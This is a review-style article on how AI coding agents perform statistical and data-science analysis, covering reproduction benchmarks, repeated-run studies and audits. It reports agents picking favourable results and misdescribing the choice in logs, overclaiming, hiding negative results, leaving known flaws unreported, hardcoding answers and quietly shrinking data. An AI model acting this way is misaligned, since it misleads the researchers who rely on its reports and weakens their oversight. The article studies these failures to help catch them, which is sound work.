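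Access to the methods section made surprisingly little difference. The agent closely matched 24% of effect sizes when given the full paper, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the agent chooses one plausible way to test the claim after seeing the data, then makes little use of further details. Results also differed by only four percentage points between instructions that encouraged support for the claim and instructions that encouraged scepticism.

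### A matching number can still be wrong

All of these studies score an agent by how closely it matches a published result, but the published result may be wrong, like the notebook answers in CoDA-Bench. If the second clinic had published the average of 57.2 minutes, an agent that repeated the clinic's mistake would count as successful.

Reproduction can catch problems such as a typing error in a table or a result that the supplied code doesn't produce. But rerunning the same code on the same data repeats any mistake in the method. Newly written code can repeat it too if the paper describes the mistaken method clearly.

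A match means even less if the agent was searching for it. Alizadeh and colleagues describe a hypothetical paper that reports an effect of 0.18 but whose code gives 0.12. An agent told to match the paper could change the control variables or drop some participants until it gets 0.18. That would show only that some version of the analysis gives the published number, and it would hide the useful finding that the authors' own code does not.

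A mismatch doesn't prove that the original authors made a mistake. The agent may have misread a column, or both analyses may be reasonable. Holtdirk and colleagues therefore recommend using automated reanalysis as a first screening and having experts judge the results.

### Testing claims on new data

The results of a sound analysis may not hold in other datasets, so researchers also carry out replications. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests whether agents can replicate studies in the social and behavioural sciences. The agent must first find suitable new data, a step that earlier benchmarks left out. Its designers also criticise most earlier benchmarks for grading only the final outcome and ignoring how human replicators work.

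Scoring a replication is harder because the correct result may differ from the published one. For some of Holtdirk and colleagues' studies, the original data were unavailable, so the agent analysed data that other researchers had collected to replicate the study. In these cases, it matched the published effect sizes less often. The agent may have made mistakes, but human replications have also often found weaker effects than the original studies. If an agent correctly analysed a third clinic's file and found that waits had risen, its result would differ from the second clinic's, but both analyses could be correct.

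## Repeated-analysis evidence: many runs on one question

Two sound analyses of the same data can disagree because a question usually leaves some decisions to the analyst. A single result doesn't show how much it depends on those decisions, so researchers collect independent answers to the same question from many people or many runs of an agent.

### 73 teams and one hypothesis

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) describes how 161 researchers in 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every team received the same international survey data, with six questions about the government's role in areas such as jobs, health care and pensions, and two measures of immigration, the stock (immigrants' share of the population) and the flow (the net change in that share).

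The teams had to submit a plan before running their analyses. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so they had little reason to look for a striking result. Their estimates still ranged from large negative to large positive effects. They submitted 1,261 statistical models, and no two were identical. The organisers coded 166 features of the models and the teams, such as the countries included and the researchers' prior beliefs, but these features left more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results unexplained.

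Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objects that the study tested several hypotheses rather than one, because the teams combined different measures of immigration with six kinds of policy support. Immigration could well affect support for pensions and for housing differently. These differences probably explain only part of the spread in results, since the organisers' calculations took into account which measures each model used.

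### How choices multiply

An analytical choice is a decision on which competent analysts may differ. Treating the second clinic's 999s as real waits would simply be a mistake. But if the clinic's file also contained dates, an analyst could reasonably go either way on these four points:

- compare averages or medians
- leave out the 12 unrecorded waits or estimate them from similar visits
- include the first month after the change or skip it because staff were still learning the system
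- adjust for the day of the week or not

These four choices have two options each, so they allow 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 different analyses. Ten such choices would allow 1,024. Suppose waits fell in 12 of the 16 analyses and rose in the four that use medians and skip the first month. Someone who saw only one of those four could not tell that waits fell in the other 12.

### Twenty runs each of Claude Code and Codex

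Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration task to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent did it 20 times with no memory of earlier runs. It first had to write a plan without running any analyses, then carry out the plan and choose a verdict of "support", "lack of support" or "not testable". The researchers compared the results with those of 20 human teams picked at random:

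| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significantly negative | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Not significant | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Significantly positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Median overlap in choices | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |

The percentages weight each team or run equally. The overlap between two analyses is the number of coded choices they share divided by the number that appear in at least one, so identical analyses score 1.

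Claude Code ran about three times as many analyses as the human teams, and its analyses were about as varied. Codex matched the teams in the number of analyses, but the overlap scores show that its analyses resembled each other more than the teams' did. Alizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that Codex also matched human diversity therefore holds only for the number. Both agents' estimates were close to the human ones for most outcomes, though Claude Code found far fewer positive effects.

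Only two of Claude Code's 20 runs, and three of Codex's, ended with the conclusion that the evidence supported the hypothesis. The prompt mentioned that an earlier study found no general effect, which may have made both agents more sceptical.

### A verdict that moved without the estimates

The researchers then repeated the experiment with two other prompts. In one, they told the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate hardly changed. The number of supporting verdicts rose only from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, and these increases could be due to chance.

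The other prompt told the agent to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". The number of verdicts supporting the hypothesis rose from three to five for Codex and from two (10%) to 18 (90%) for Claude Code. But the share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

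Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing decision rules. A decision rule states in advance which results will count as support, such as a significant negative effect on at least four of the six outcomes. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans had such a rule, and it quoted a rule in ten of its conclusions. Under the prompt to confirm the hypothesis, eight plans had a rule, and it quoted a rule in only two conclusions. The agent clearly loosened its criteria in only three runs. Without a fixed rule, it could present a mixed set of estimates as support.

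But leaving the rule out of the plan can't be the whole explanation. Only 12 plans lacked a rule, but 18 runs ended in support, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have ended in support. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. A rule in the plan therefore offers little protection unless someone checks that the conclusion follows it.

### Nearly 5,000 runs with assigned personas

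In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) varied the instructions on a larger scale. They used three data sets, each with one hypothesis: that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance slows programmers down, and that people who watch more TV news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 or one of two Qwen3 models.

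Each agent's prompt also gave it one of five personas, which described how it should approach the work. One was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one was convinced of it. The fourth had to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support for the hypothesis. The fifth had the same task, with more pressure and an instruction to keep this goal out of its report.

In trial runs, some agents had invented results or recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. The researchers therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit the full transcript of every run. It accepted 3,303 of 4,946 runs, or 67%. It rejected 23% of the runs with the neutral persona and 57% of those with the most extreme one. Its lowest rejection rate for any model, 18%, was for runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself. Those runs may have been better, or the auditor may have favoured its own way of working.

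The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the most extreme persona than with the doubtful one, by 34 percentage points for TV news and 66 for programming. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gaps but did not close them. The choice of language model also made a large difference for the football and programming questions. Even the accepted runs included both positive and negative estimates for TV news.

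### Why the estimates were stable in one study only

These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Alizadeh and colleagues found stable estimates when they pooled every estimate from every run, whereas Bertran and colleagues had each agent report one main estimate. If an agent produces 50 estimates, ten of them significantly negative, it can call the evidence mixed or lead with one of the ten without changing any of the estimates. Claude Code's verdicts, which moved by 80 percentage points, are closer to what Bertran and colleagues measured.

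The studies also all found that a stated belief has less effect than an instruction to find support. In Bertran and colleagues' runs, the results from the doubtful and convinced personas differed only modestly.

Writing a plan in advance may also have kept the estimates stable. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used the same immigration question without such a plan. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried ten analyses in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results, and then picked one of the 100 analyses to report.

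In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. The gap between their results grew as they explored and widened again when they picked their final analyses, reaching 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. When early results were negative, an anti-immigration agent took them as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed them to differences between countries and changed the method.

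The results also depend on the language model. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) reran this experiment on a corrected version of the data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported significant negative effects and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant positive ones. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief. Bertran and colleagues used models older than any of these, so their exact percentages may no longer apply.

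### Picking the result that looks best

Selective reporting means running several analyses and presenting only those with a preferred result. If there is no real effect and each of 16 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.56.

The true figure would usually be lower because analyses of the same data overlap, but an agent can try many more than 16. One run by Miao and colleagues included about 100 analyses, took roughly 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

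Newer models still report results selectively, even if an assigned belief no longer influences them. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured at two dates, and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would be significant about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

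Every model except GPT-6-Luna adjusted nearly all its significant findings for the number of tests it had run. But these models always gave the unadjusted number when they filled in the p-value for their one finding, so a user who read only that number would not have seen the adjustment.

Checking the final report may not help either, because each analysis can be sound on its own when the problem lies in how the agent chose it from the others. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of Miao and colleagues' 160 reported analyses. In a sample of 40, a majority of the human reviewers accepted 78% of the analyses.

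Unlike a person, an agent can repeat an analysis without remembering the first attempt, so researchers can measure how strongly it selects among results. In one test, Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna write for a pro-immigration think tank and lead with its most compelling finding. The agent tried six outcomes and chose support for the unemployed because it had "the clearest negative estimate", with a p-value of 0.0123. The agent nevertheless described the search in its log as a check rather than a choice based on results.

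The researchers then reran the agent 1,000 times, each time on 16 of the 46 countries. In half of these smaller data sets, the chosen analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the original. The agent picked the same analysis in 15.8% of those runs, but in only 6.4% of the others. If *p* is the original p-value and *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>0</sub> are these two rates, the corrected p-value is

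*p* *a*<sub>1</sub> / [*p* *a*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *p*) *a*<sub>0</sub>] ≈ 0.030.

If the agent had picked the analysis equally often in both cases, the p-value would have stayed at 0.0123. Here the evidence weakens but remains significant.

In the simulated trials, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 reruns for each analysis. However, when the programme did raise employment, by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test with 240 reruns detected the effect only 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. The method assumes that the agent selects in much the same way on part of the data as on the full data.

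### Reporting the whole distribution

When repeating an analysis takes little effort, an analyst can also report many defensible analyses together, a practice known as multiverse analysis. A typical chart shows every estimate in order of size and marks the choices behind each one. Readers can see whether a conclusion holds across most analyses or depends on one choice.

Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, for about $100. The estimated effect was negative in 71% of them. The middle 95% ranged from strongly significant negative effects to significant positive ones. Analyses that used the stock of immigrants tended strongly toward negative estimates, while those that used the flow tended toward positive ones. This partly supports Engzell's objection, because some of the disagreement concerns what "more immigration" means.

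Miao and colleagues also propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the possible analyses:

*m* = 2 × min(share of results at or below it, share at or above it).

Suppose the second clinic's manager reports the largest increase among the 16 analyses. Only one of the 16 results is that high, so *m* = 2 × 1/16 = 0.125. An m-value concerns how results vary between analyses of one sample, rather than between samples as a p-value does. One human team's immigration estimate was about 12 standard errors below zero, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual test, but its m-value was 0.03.

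An analysis with a low m-value can still be correct. If most agents left the 999s in the clinic's data, the few that removed them might look extreme. A negative estimate in 71% of analyses also doesn't mean there is a 71% chance that the true effect is negative, because the percentage depends on which analyses the researchers include and how often each kind appears.

Bad options can therefore distort the distribution. If someone treated keeping the 999s as a legitimate option, the clinic would have a fifth choice and 32 analyses, half of them with the same mistake. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping agents' analytical choices, argues for judging each option across all runs as well as judging each complete analysis.

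Repeated runs can also show whether a written method is specific enough. If agents following the method produce widely different estimates, it needs to be more specific. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team that had studied the football data. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the details the team had left open made little difference.

### Why agreement between runs can mislead

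Repeated runs can reveal an unstable result, as Kohler and colleagues' reruns did, but agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports an experiment in which 150 agents analysed the same stock-market data. Of the 100 agents running Claude Sonnet, 87% measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which is how closely price changes follow earlier ones. All 50 agents running Claude Opus used variance ratios, another accepted method. A user who ran only Opus would have seen every agent choose a method that few Sonnet agents chose.

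Such choices can reverse a conclusion. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. Written reviews by other AI agents hardly reduced the disagreement. When the agents then saw the five highest-rated papers, their results converged because they imitated those papers, although they had no new evidence about the market.

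A simple formula shows how little extra runs may add. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* equally accurate runs is as precise as the average of

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent analyses. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 runs are worth about 1.9 independent analyses, and no number of runs can be worth more than two.

Using models from different companies may reduce the correlation, but those models can still make the same choices. Claude Code and Codex both adjusted for national income per person in every analysis of the immigration data, compared with about 8% of the human teams' analyses. Alizadeh and colleagues also list 32 choices that human teams made but neither agent did.

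All the runs also share the same data, so even if a thousand of them agreed on the first clinic's waiting times, they couldn't show whether the new booking system had affected those times.

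## Audit evidence: errors found by reading agents' code, and the checks that catch them

Comparing repeated runs can't reveal a mistake that they all share. In an audit, reviewers look for such mistakes by reading the agent's code, logs and report, and they record each fault they find. They don't need to know the right answer, so they can also audit open-ended research, and they can object to an analysis whose answer happens to be correct.

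### Mistakes that raise the score

An October 2026 audit examined agents' solutions to 220 data-science tasks. According to SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), most solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as testing a predictive model improperly, and neither stronger models nor more complex scaffolds prevented this. Solutions with train-test leakage tended to report higher accuracy. SnipVote is a news digest with summaries written by language models, and "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. But the link between leakage and high scores is well understood, and other researchers have measured it.

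To find out how well a predictive model will work, an analyst builds it on some cases and tests it on others. Leakage occurs when the analyst builds the model with information reserved for testing, or with information that won't exist yet when the model is used. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, defines leakage by the time and purpose of the prediction rather than by a fixed list of forbidden columns. Suppose the clinic wants to predict, when a patient books, whether that patient will wait more than an hour. A column recording when each patient went home would make the predictions look excellent, but the clinic won't have that information at booking.

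Leakage can also come from doing the steps in the wrong order. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard demonstration in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They generated 50 cases in two equal classes, with 5,000 random predictors. The predictors are unrelated to the classes, so every method has a true error rate of 50%.

They first used all 50 cases to pick the 100 predictors that correlated most strongly with the classes. Then they tested a simple classifier on those predictors by cross-validation. This method splits the cases into several parts, builds the classifier on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. Over 50 repetitions with new random data, the average error rate was 3%.

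A rough calculation shows why. With 50 cases, the correlation between a random predictor and the classes typically misses zero by about 1/√50 ≈ 0.14. Among 5,000 such predictors, the top 100 will have correlations beyond about ±0.33 by luck alone. On each of these, the averages of the two classes differ by roughly 0.75 standard deviations, and together they put the centres of the classes about

√100 × 0.75 = 7.5

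standard deviations apart. The cases that cross-validation later holds out helped to produce these lucky correlations, so they fit the pattern too. New cases would not.

The correct procedure repeats the selection in every round of cross-validation, using only that round's training cases. The estimated error then returns to about 50%. The two versions can contain almost the same lines of code in a different order, and neither produces an error message.

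Leakage often has a much smaller effect in ordinary tables. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five kinds of leakage on eight datasets with three types of predictive model. The three most harmful kinds, which involved using the answers too early or reusing the same observations for building and testing, raised apparent accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points on average. Transforming the columns before the split, without using the answers, made almost no difference. An auditor who finds a leak therefore still has to estimate how much it changed the result.

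*LeakBench* (2026) tests whether agents avoid leakage from variables that become available only after the moment of prediction. In one comparison on data from several hospitals, leakage raised the AUPRC from 0.14 to 0.28. AUPRC is high when a model finds rare cases without raising many false alarms. On another real dataset, leakage raised AUPRC by 0.38 but AUROC, a more familiar measure of how well a model ranks patients, by only 0.07. A reviewer who looked only at AUROC might have missed the problem.

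No one told the agents in LeakBench to cheat. Two automatic methods that chose variables for accuracy picked the leaking ones, which gave them the highest apparent scores but made them fail the audit. Four language models small enough to run locally also picked leaking variables, whether or not the prompt emphasized accuracy. The larger models picked fewer, but none avoided them entirely.

People make the same leakage errors as agents. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) recounts that Kapoor and Narayanan found documented leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields and observed that published code rarely includes the well-known fix. Language models are trained partly on published code, so they may have learned some of their leakage errors from it.

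### One hundred research projects from start to finish

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audited whole research projects, using 100 tasks built from published papers in seven scientific fields. In 70 tasks, the agent received a summary of earlier work and an unresolved problem, but not the paper's method or results. The other 30 had a measurable target. Eight combinations of model and scaffold, including Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, attempted each task once. The 800 trajectories averaged 92 steps and ended with the agent reviewing its own report.

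Experts read some of the trajectories and sorted what had gone wrong into 45 kinds of failure. An AI judge then looked for these failures in all 800, with access to the code, logs, data and reports. These were among the most common:

| Failure | Share of trajectories |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
| It overclaimed and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
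| Its method did not support its conclusion | 77.5% |
| Its code did not do what the report described | 72.1% |
| It relied on circular validation or a similar shortcut | 69.0% |
| The report contained claims that no run supported | 60.5% |

Circular validation means testing a claim in a way that can't fail. An agent would do this if it assumed that the new booking system saves time when filling in the first clinic's 60 missing wait times, and then cited the lower average as proof.

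Crashes, numerical problems and other engineering faults made up only 7.9% of the failures. In many of the rest, the agent's own files contradicted its report. One agent, which was predicting how much heating and cooling buildings need, discovered that its comparison baseline was broken. Changing one line would have fixed it, but the agent left it alone and opened its abstract with the claim that depended on the broken baseline.

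Another agent had to learn from examples how to solve several kinds of equation. The instructions for one kind happened to state the exact solution, sin(π*x*). The agent submitted that formula without opening the training data, and the formula's error was close to zero. A program that scored only the answer would have given the agent nearly full marks.

Three experts had labelled 50 of the trajectories, refining the definitions over five rounds. Fei and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

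κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of labels on which two reviewers agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The experts reached 0.85 with one another in the last round, and the judge reached 0.75 with the experts.

The percentages may still be too high. The judge's error rates on those 50 trajectories imply that the experts found about 11 of the 45 failure types in a typical trajectory, while the judge recorded about 16 per trajectory in the full audit. The researchers' software also sent the judge's analyses back if they weren't detailed enough, which may have encouraged it to find more failures. Fei and colleagues are less confident in one group of labels, which includes the most common failure in the table. Human researchers'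 projects would also show some of these failures under the same rules, so the audit doesn't show how agents compare with people.

Fei and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the models rather than the scaffolds, because all eight pairings of model and scaffold had similar problems. But each model ran in only one scaffold, and six of the eight used Claude Code, so the study can't separate the effects of the two. The models did differ in how often they made up results, which the judge found in three of Claude Opus 4.8's 100 trajectories and 36 of Qwen3.7-Max's. Overclaiming was among the ten most common failures for every model.

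*Beyond Execution* (Yu et al., 2026) describes further shortcuts that leave the code running normally. Agents silently shrank datasets, cut training short, or replaced a failed component with a function that looked up the answers.

### Plots that agents misread

People often check an analysis by drawing a chart. Agents can do this too, since many scaffolds let the model view images. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined whether checking charts helps agents. The pipeline is software for experiments in which scientists use light to activate particular nerve cells in fruit flies and measure how the flies' behaviour changes. It has seven stages, from finding the flies in video to running the statistical tests.

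The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each in two scaffolds, with three attempts per stage. The agents handled several stages well when they worked on each separately, but none managed to track the flies' bodies through the video. For that stage they had no correct examples and no score to optimize, so they had to judge their own results, as scientists do, by drawing the tracked positions over the video.

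Horstmann and colleagues compared the versions that agents produced in eight tracking attempts. In six, the agent submitted a version worse than its best, and in four of those, the submitted version was also worse than its first. One agent submitted tracks that marked every detected fly beside its true position and included many flies that did not exist. A person looking at the same picture would have seen these errors at once.

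The researchers also sorted the cases in which agents looked at images. Sometimes the agent had drawn a plot that couldn't answer its question. Other times the plot showed a real fault, but the agent missed it or explained it away as harmless. In every task where agents looked at images, these failures outnumbered the cases in which a plot led to a repair.

Agents did much better when they had a score to improve. In another stage, they had labelled examples and a score for locating 21 points on each fly's body. In every attempt with more than one version, the last version was better than the first, and in nine of 11 the agent submitted its best version.

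The agents attempted the whole pipeline 12 times and, across all attempts, identified only one of 48 fly lines with significant changes in behaviour. When the researchers supplied correct results for all the earlier stages, Claude Code passed the final statistical stage in two of three attempts and Codex in one of three. The earlier stages had therefore caused much of the failure. In four cases during those stages, an agent confused processor time with elapsed time, concluded that a training run had taken 13 to 42 times longer than it had, and stopped it early.

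Newer models may read plots better, and this is one pipeline in one field.

### The same coding errors in separate runs

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, tested Claude on records from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, covering 7,802 patients with neovascular age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease. Researchers had already published an analysis of these records and its R script, which gave the auditors a reference. In nine runs, Claude only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received a clinical objective, wrote a statistical plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it carried out a plan that the investigators had written. Each set had three runs in each of three Claude products, Chat, Code and Cowork.

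All nine of Claude's own plans chose the right statistical framework, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI agents fail at independent clinical data analysis*. Its estimates of how long patients typically went before an event were also nearly identical to the reference, at 2.03 to 2.04 years for the first outcome. The errors came in selecting patients and in a more complicated regression. The regression gives a hazard ratio, the factor by which the rate of an event changes for each step in another variable. Wu and colleagues report these results for the first outcome when Claude carried out its own plans:

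| Run | Patients included | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| Chat 1 | 5,794 | None (crashed) |
| Chat 2 and 3 | 5,794 | 1.075 |
| Code 1, 2 and 3 | 5,794 | 1.075 |
| Cowork 1 | 5,978 | 1.427 |
| Cowork 2 | 5,978 | 1.329 |
| Cowork 3 | 5,794 | 1.427 |

Seven of the nine runs lost the same number of patients, 184. Five gave a hazard ratio of 1.075, which would suggest that sharpness of vision hardly matters. In those runs, Claude had calculated the ratio for one letter on an eye chart. The reference value seems to be for five letters, because 1.075<sup>5</sup> ≈ 1.436. Changing the unit doesn't affect how well the regression fits (the usual measure of fit was 0.749 in both the reference and these runs), so someone has to know which unit the question calls for.

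A user who repeated the analysis three times in Claude Code would have received the same ratio each time, calculated from the same incomplete set of patients.

In the run listed as Cowork 2, Claude wrote the best plan of the nine, which excluded the number of eye injections from the regression, but its code included it. Patients receive more injections the longer doctors follow them, so a total count can bring information from the future into the regression, much as leakage does.

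Yesil reports that only eight of the 17 written summaries were fully satisfactory and that two runs contained major errors that would matter to doctors. The agent also did not disclose that it had rerun an analysis after a crash.

### Rerunning the code from scratch

The simplest check is to copy the original data and the final script into a new sandbox, run the script once and compare its output with the report. This exposes numbers that the code doesn't produce and results that depend on variables or edited files left over from earlier work, such as a column that the agent divided by 60 twice. The survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) cites a benchmark, DSEval, in which silent changes to data held in the session caused up to 27% of failures. Some of those runs had still given correct final answers.

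A clean rerun of the textbook example would simply confirm the misleading 3%.

A rerun can also confirm a result that the program never calculated. One agent that Fei and colleagues audited had to search for a setting that reduces errors in quantum computing. Its program contained a real search, but returned an answer typed into the code unless the user switched the search on. Anyone who ran the program as delivered would have got the reported answer. The agent had described this arrangement in a comment, so someone reading the code could have found it.

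### Data with a known answer

A reviewer can also change the data so that the correct result is known in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues propose two quick tests of this general kind, which make reasonable changes to the data to see whether an agent can tell signal from noise.

For a predictive model, the reviewer can shuffle the outcomes at random and rerun the entire analysis, including the choice of predictors. With two equal classes, a sound analysis should then have an error rate of about 50%. In the textbook example, the faulty analysis would again give about 3%, which reveals the leak.

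Shuffling doesn't expose a column recorded after the event, such as the time a patient went home, because it also breaks the link between that column and the outcome. The model then does no better than chance and appears sound. To catch this kind of leak, a reviewer has to find out when each column was recorded.

The opposite test adds an effect of known size. If the clinic's manager adds five minutes to every later wait, the average for that period should rise by exactly five minutes. A script that drops every wait over two hours may fail, because the added minutes can push some visits over the limit. But the script that counted the first clinic's false zeros would pass, because each zero becomes a five and the average still rises by five minutes.

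Sometimes a known total is enough to catch an error. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a test of how well agents reuse neuroscience data, suggests that people who share data also provide expected statistics and working analysis code. A note that the first outcome should include 5,978 patients would have exposed the error in seven of the nine clinical runs.

### Searching for typed-in results

Software can search scripts for results that an agent typed in instead of calculating. Kohler and colleagues had a language model do this search for their rebuilt tables. Such searches are fast, but people may have to review many false alarms.

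*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, uses a related search for leaked answers. The search covers all the files, messages and logs that an agent could see, and is deliberately oversensitive. It produced 348 hits in seven tasks. People read each one in context and found no real leak. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which the agents had used for test cases they had made up.

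A search for suspicious lists of numbers can also miss an answer typed in as a formula, as with the agent that submitted sin(π*x*). In the quantum program, a search could find the stored answer, but a reviewer would still have to trace which part of the code ran.

Even a perfect search for invented or placeholder output would miss most errors. *OmicsBench* (2026), a test on biological data, classifies why attempts failed. Invented or placeholder output accounted for 20% of the classified failures with Grok 4.3 and at most 7% with any other combination of model and scaffold. Submitting far too many or too few results was the most common failure for every combination, at 25% to 71%.

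### Fixing the plan in advance

A written plan gives the reviewer something to compare the code with. It can also prevent errors if it covers the decisions that would otherwise have gone wrong.

*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (2026) measured how much agents overstated their scores when they held out test data at random. Agents built models to predict outcomes 20 days ahead and stated the score they expected. The 20-day windows of successive periods overlapped, so an agent that held out periods at random tested its model on cases almost identical to those it had used to build it. In 26 of the 28 runs that did this, the claimed score was more than 0.2 above the real one. When the prompt required agents to keep neighbouring periods together and leave a gap before the test, no claim was more than 0.049 too high.

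Some agents found the problem without this instruction. On the tasks that left the choice open, Claude Sonnet held out random periods in 18 of its 35 runs, Claude Opus in five and Claude Fable in none. Fable cost 15 times as much per run as Sonnet. A one-sentence instruction about the test method was a much cheaper protection, but whoever wrote it had to know about the leak already.

The injection count in the clinical study shows that an agent may not follow its own plan. A language model can do much of the checking for this. Nesta, a British innovation charity, has tested Claude on the charity's analytical work. It considers Claude suitable for comparing code with a plan written beforehand, but leaves questions of method and judgement to its staff. Comparing code with a plan won't catch a mistake in the plan, or a missing-value code that nobody knew about when they wrote the plan.

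### A second model as reviewer

Fei and colleagues tested two AI reviewers against the experts' labels for the 50 trajectories. One, Claude Opus 5, read only the transcript and answered in a single reply. The other was an agent that could open all the files and run code.

| Reviewer | Failures found (recall) | Reported failures that were real (precision) | Agreement with experts (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
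| Model with the transcript only | 63.5% | 70.2% | 0.53 |
| Agent with all the files | 80.7% | 85.4% | 0.75 |

Even the better reviewer missed about one failure in five. Its advantage probably came partly from the files and partly from its detailed instructions, since the two reviewers differed in both. The researchers had refined the list of failures using these same trajectories, so an AI reviewer might do worse on unfamiliar work.

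Naik and colleagues instructed their reviewing agent to write its own short program for each item in its rubric. The reviewer may read the other agent's code and data but not change them, and it may not retrain the model. For every finding about the modelling, it must cite a number it has calculated. In one check, it looks for a single column that predicts the outcome almost perfectly, a common sign of leakage. This check would catch a column recording when a patient went home, but it would miss the leak in the textbook example, where each of the 100 predictors is only weakly related to the classes.

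Agents also have to act on what a review finds. In Fei and colleagues' audit, agents often identified the fatal flaw themselves but left the report unchanged. The researchers suggest that the scaffold could reject such a report until the agent changes the result or the claim. That would help only with flaws that the agent or a reviewer has noticed.

Asking the model to review its work may correct only small errors. In *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* (Rosidi, 2026), the model fixed a wrong row count during a review pass but approved two wrong conclusions. Although this is one person's experience with three datasets, it fits the larger audit, in which errors of interpretation were far more common than crashes.

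Reviewers shouldn't rely on an agent's written reasoning, because the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for oversight.

### Expert review

An expert who knows where the data came from can catch errors using facts that may not be in the file. For example, a doctor may know that a hazard ratio for vision should be given per five letters on an eye chart, and a hospital's data manager may know that staff enter a diagnosis code after the patient has left.

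Experts also miss errors, including their own. When Horstmann and colleagues had several people check the reference programs for their fly tasks, the checks revealed bugs that peer review had missed. People also wrote the 294 papers with leakage. Expert review is slow as well. Fei and colleagues used an AI judge because having people read all 800 trajectories would have cost too much.

Agents' mistakes are hard to learn to recognise. In the tests for *Neurodata Without Boredom*, agents often made different mistakes when they repeated a task, and they reached correct answers in different ways. Many faulty solutions looked reasonable until someone inspected them closely.

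The errors an expert can find depend heavily on what the expert receives. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 papers written by nine AI agents. They found integrity defects in 114, and no paper met all the criteria that scientists had set. The results suggest that checking only the final manuscript has limits. In the clinical study, a reviewer with only the agent's report could have seen that it covered 5,794 patients, but would have needed the original data or the published analysis to discover that 184 were missing.

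## Evidence from people who analyse data with agents

Most people who use agents work alongside them rather than reviewing their work from outside. They give the agent instructions, read its suggestions and put their own names on the result. They may catch a mistake such as the second clinic's 999s, or they may adopt the agent's choices without considering the alternatives.

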